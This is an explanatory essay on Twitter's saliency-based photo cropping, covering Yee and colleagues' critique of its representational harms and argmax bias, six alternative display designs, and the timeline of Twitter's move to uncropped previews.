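According to Tech Brew, the people whose eye movements train saliency models are often college students. Software that crops around the point the model scores highest applies their average gaze to everyone's pictures. Yee and colleagues object that this imposes a "normative gaze", a single standard of what is interesting, and limits how people express their identity and values. The company doesn't need such a standard if users choose how to crop their own pictures.

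Automatic cropping also interferes with self-representation, which Collins recommends as a way to counter stereotypes. If a footballer posts a photo of herself lifting a trophy and the preview shows only her torso and shirt number, the software has removed some of what she wanted to show.

Katzman and colleagues describe a related loss when software tags people by gender or race based on their appearance, without their knowledge or consent. They call this denying people the ability to self-identify, and they class it as a harm to individuals because it need not change any group's standing. But patterns of such denials can cause all four representational harms they distinguish. A system with tags only for men and women mislabels individual non-binary people and also erases them as a group.

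Katzman and colleagues' account helps with the case of a badly cropped lunch photo. The poster loses a little control, which is a small individual harm, but no group is worse off. If women who post sports photos keep having their heads cropped out, the individual losses add up to a stereotype. Yee and colleagues tend to treat the loss of choice as a representational harm in itself, which is harder to defend. The comparison between tagging and cropping is limited, though, because a tag assigns a person to a group and a crop doesn't.

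### How small differences become large ones

Suppose a photo shows two faces, the preview has room for one, and the model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The software picks the face with the higher score, so every preview of that photo shows the first face. Even an exact tie would produce the same crop each time if the software always broke ties the same way. This is called argmax bias, after the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest value.

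The same thing can happen across many photos. Take 1,000 pictures (again invented), each showing one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person. The lighter-skinned person scores 0.51 in 800 of them and 0.49 in the other 200. Picking the top score shows the lighter-skinned person 80% of the time. If the software instead chose at random, using the scores as probabilities, the lighter-skinned person's share would be

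$$0.8\times 0.51+0.2\times 0.49=0.506$$

The parity ratio rises from 200/800 = 0.25 to 494/506, or about 0.98, although the scores have not changed.

Yee and colleagues expect social media to make the effect worse, because a few popular pictures get a large share of the attention. Viewers who see only one crop may link an event with the person shown and forget others who deserved as much credit. The researchers present this as a theory that user studies could test, and they leave measuring the effect to later work.

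### Six ways to show a photo

The paper compares Twitter's method with five alternatives and rates them by the authors' own judgment. "Risk" here means only the risk of unequal treatment when a photo has several strong focal points, not other harms from cropping.

| Option | User's control | Automation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the top-scoring point (Twitter's method) | None | Full | High |
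| Pick a point at random, weighted by score | None | Full | Reduced |
| Crop around an average of the points | None | Full | Reduced |
| Let the user choose among the top *k* points | Some | Some | Greatly reduced |
| Let the user set the focal point | Full | None | None |
| Don't crop, or add padding to fit | Photo appears as uploaded | Full | None |

Random sampling would bring the hypothetical 80–20 split close to even, but the person posting would still have no control over the crop and could no longer predict it. The same photo posted twice might be cropped differently, and some crops would show only background, such as a wall. Sampling might not help much with viral posts either, because if the software chose the crop once, at the time of posting, everyone who saw the post would see the same face.

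Averaging treats the two people almost equally, but the crop sometimes shows neither of them. If the faces are 1,000 pixels apart and the software weights their positions by score, the focal point falls 0.49 × 1,000 = 490 pixels from the first face, almost halfway between them. In the viral picture of Obama and McConnell, the focal point would fall in the white space between the two men. Adding a line of text at the bottom of a photo could also move the crop.

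A company that cared only about demographic parity might reasonably adopt either method. But both get the same rating for user control as the software they would replace.

The next two options involve the user. In the first, the user chooses among *k* points. A larger *k* makes a good crop more likely but gives the user more to look through, and the points may all cluster in one part of the picture. In the second, the user sets a focal point once, and the software can reuse it for every shape of preview.

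Yee and colleagues think it ideal to show the original photo wherever possible. This needs no model, and people who want a tighter picture can crop it before they upload it, knowing how it will look. Very long or wide photos are harder to show this way because they either shrink until they are unreadable or leave a lot of empty padding. They also suggest a hybrid in which the software proposes a crop, asks the user to confirm it when the top-scoring points are far apart, and lets users set a different focal point.

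### Objections to handing over the choice

Choosing a crop takes users time and attention. If people posted a million photos a day and spent five seconds setting the focal point of each, that would take nearly 1,400 hours a day, often for pictures whose framing they didn't care about. Yee and colleagues recognise this problem from a 1997 debate between the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman favoured interfaces that people operate directly, and Maes favoured software agents that act on their behalf. Yee and colleagues think the two approaches can be combined, and prefer designs that save users' attention while preserving their sense of control.

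Their hybrid answers much of this objection. Showing the whole photo requires no extra work from the poster, but it has drawbacks for readers. Twitter had introduced cropping partly to fit more tweets on the screen, and Yee and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic crops helped people recognise what was in a picture faster.

A harder problem is that the person posting may not be the person pictured. Neither Obama nor McConnell posted the image of them used in this case. Yee and colleagues note that a crop can harm either the user or someone in the photo, yet their remedies give control only to the user. Collins's argument about self-representation applies well to a selfie but gives much less support to a stranger's control over a picture of someone else, and the paper doesn't resolve this problem. Displaying images uncropped helps a little, since the software no longer cuts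 anyone out, but a hostile poster can still crop someone out before uploading.

Users may also crop with the same biases as the software. Jutta Williams, the META team's product lead, told Tech Brew that training on eye-tracking data was like "multiplying, 100 million times, an unconscious bias". Yee and colleagues did not study whether that data caused the disparities they found. If it did, users may share the bias. If they picked the lighter-skinned person 60% of the time, the gap would be wider than the 54–46 split in the parity test. Yee and colleagues concede that letting users choose among salient points would "shift the problem" to them.

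The argument about argmax bias is a partial reply. People differ and look at the particular photo, so a slight shared preference need not produce the same result every time. But if most posters hold the same stereotype about engineers, their crops will reflect it. Anyone who values user control only as a way to reduce representational harm would then have to check whether it worked. Someone who thinks people are entitled to decide how they appear has a reason to support user control even if the overall split is no better, at least for their own pictures.

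Because Yee and colleagues left user studies for later, they had no evidence of how people would use these options. Twitter's trial of uncropped photos could have supplied some, but Twitter reported only "positive feedback", without figures.

### Whether the argument changed the product

Twitter had promised to change course before the researchers published anything:

- **1 October 2020.** Twitter undertook to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to follow the design principle "what you see is what you get". A photo would look the same in the published tweet as in the composer, the box where people write it. The company expected exceptions for very long or wide photos.
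- **November 2020.** Yee and colleagues collected the celebrity pictures for their study.
- **March 2021.** Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full to a small group of users on iOS and Android.
- **5 May 2021.** It extended this to everyone using those apps, for tweets with a single image, according to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today*.
- **18 May 2021.** Yee and colleagues released their paper, which recommended removing saliency cropping.
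- **19 May 2021.** Rumman Chowdhury, the head of META, wrote on Twitter's blog that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

The change had reached every iOS and Android user 13 days before the paper was published, so its publication can't have caused the change. Yee's research probably didn't prompt the October promise either. She told Tech Brew that when the complaints reached her on 21 September 2020, she reacted with "What the heck is saliency?" Twitter made the promise ten days later, and it was already writing about giving people "more visibility and control". The paper says that Twitter committed to the changes after users raised concerns.

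The research could still have had some influence inside the company. Tech Brew reported that the investigation took four months, so colleagues may have seen results before the May launch, and perhaps before the March trial. Chowdhury's post can be read that way, since she lists among the team's conclusions that "not everything on Twitter is a good candidate for an algorithm" and then describes the new display. But she also writes that the trial was meant to improve people's experience of viewing photos, and that Twitter launched the feature widely after good feedback. She also did not witness first-hand how the change began, since she was interviewing for her job around the time of the October promise and joined while the study was under way.

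The public complaints are therefore the best-supported cause. The paper added a reason not to settle for a fairer model. In October 2020 Twitter had said only that more choice "may help reduce the risk of harm". By May 2021 it had a developed argument that people should decide how to crop their images even if the software treated every group equally. No public evidence shows that this argument changed what the company built.

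### What happened to the change

The May launch only partly delivered "what you see is what you get". In September 2021, Twitter spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told Tech Brew that retiring the algorithm was still "a work in progress". Standard-shaped photos appeared uncropped in the Home Timeline on phones, but the website still cropped them.

The web version followed on 10 November 2021, six months after the apps. According to PetaPixel's *Twitter Finally Enables Full-Size Photos on the Web* (2021), photos could still appear slightly cropped, though much less than before. Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* reported larger exceptions: tweets embedded in other websites still showed photos cropped closer to a square, and images attached to links were still cropped to 16:9. Neither outlet reported whether the saliency model produced those crops.

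Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022 and reportedly laid off the META team within a week, as Amnesty International USA (2022) noted in a statement of concern. VentureBeat reported that the company had let the whole team go, and Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs. Kristian Lum, who had worked with Yee on measuring inequality in recommendations, said the layoffs covered the "entire META team minus one", according to Analytics Insight. Chowdhury said the company had already put her group's work on hold because of the coming takeover.

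X, formerly Twitter, has since changed how it displays posts with several pictures. During 2026 it began replacing the grid of small thumbnails with a row that readers swipe sideways, as Altug (2026) explains in *Twitter Carousel*, a guide for a company that sells posting tools. The first picture appears in full with the edge of the next one beside it, which encourages people to swipe. Posters can choose which picture readers see whole by putting it first.

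Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X expands access to video creation features* that by late November 2026 a post could hold up to 20 images or videos, and X had given all users an editor for altering photos before posting. Neither article describes how X now displays a single photo.
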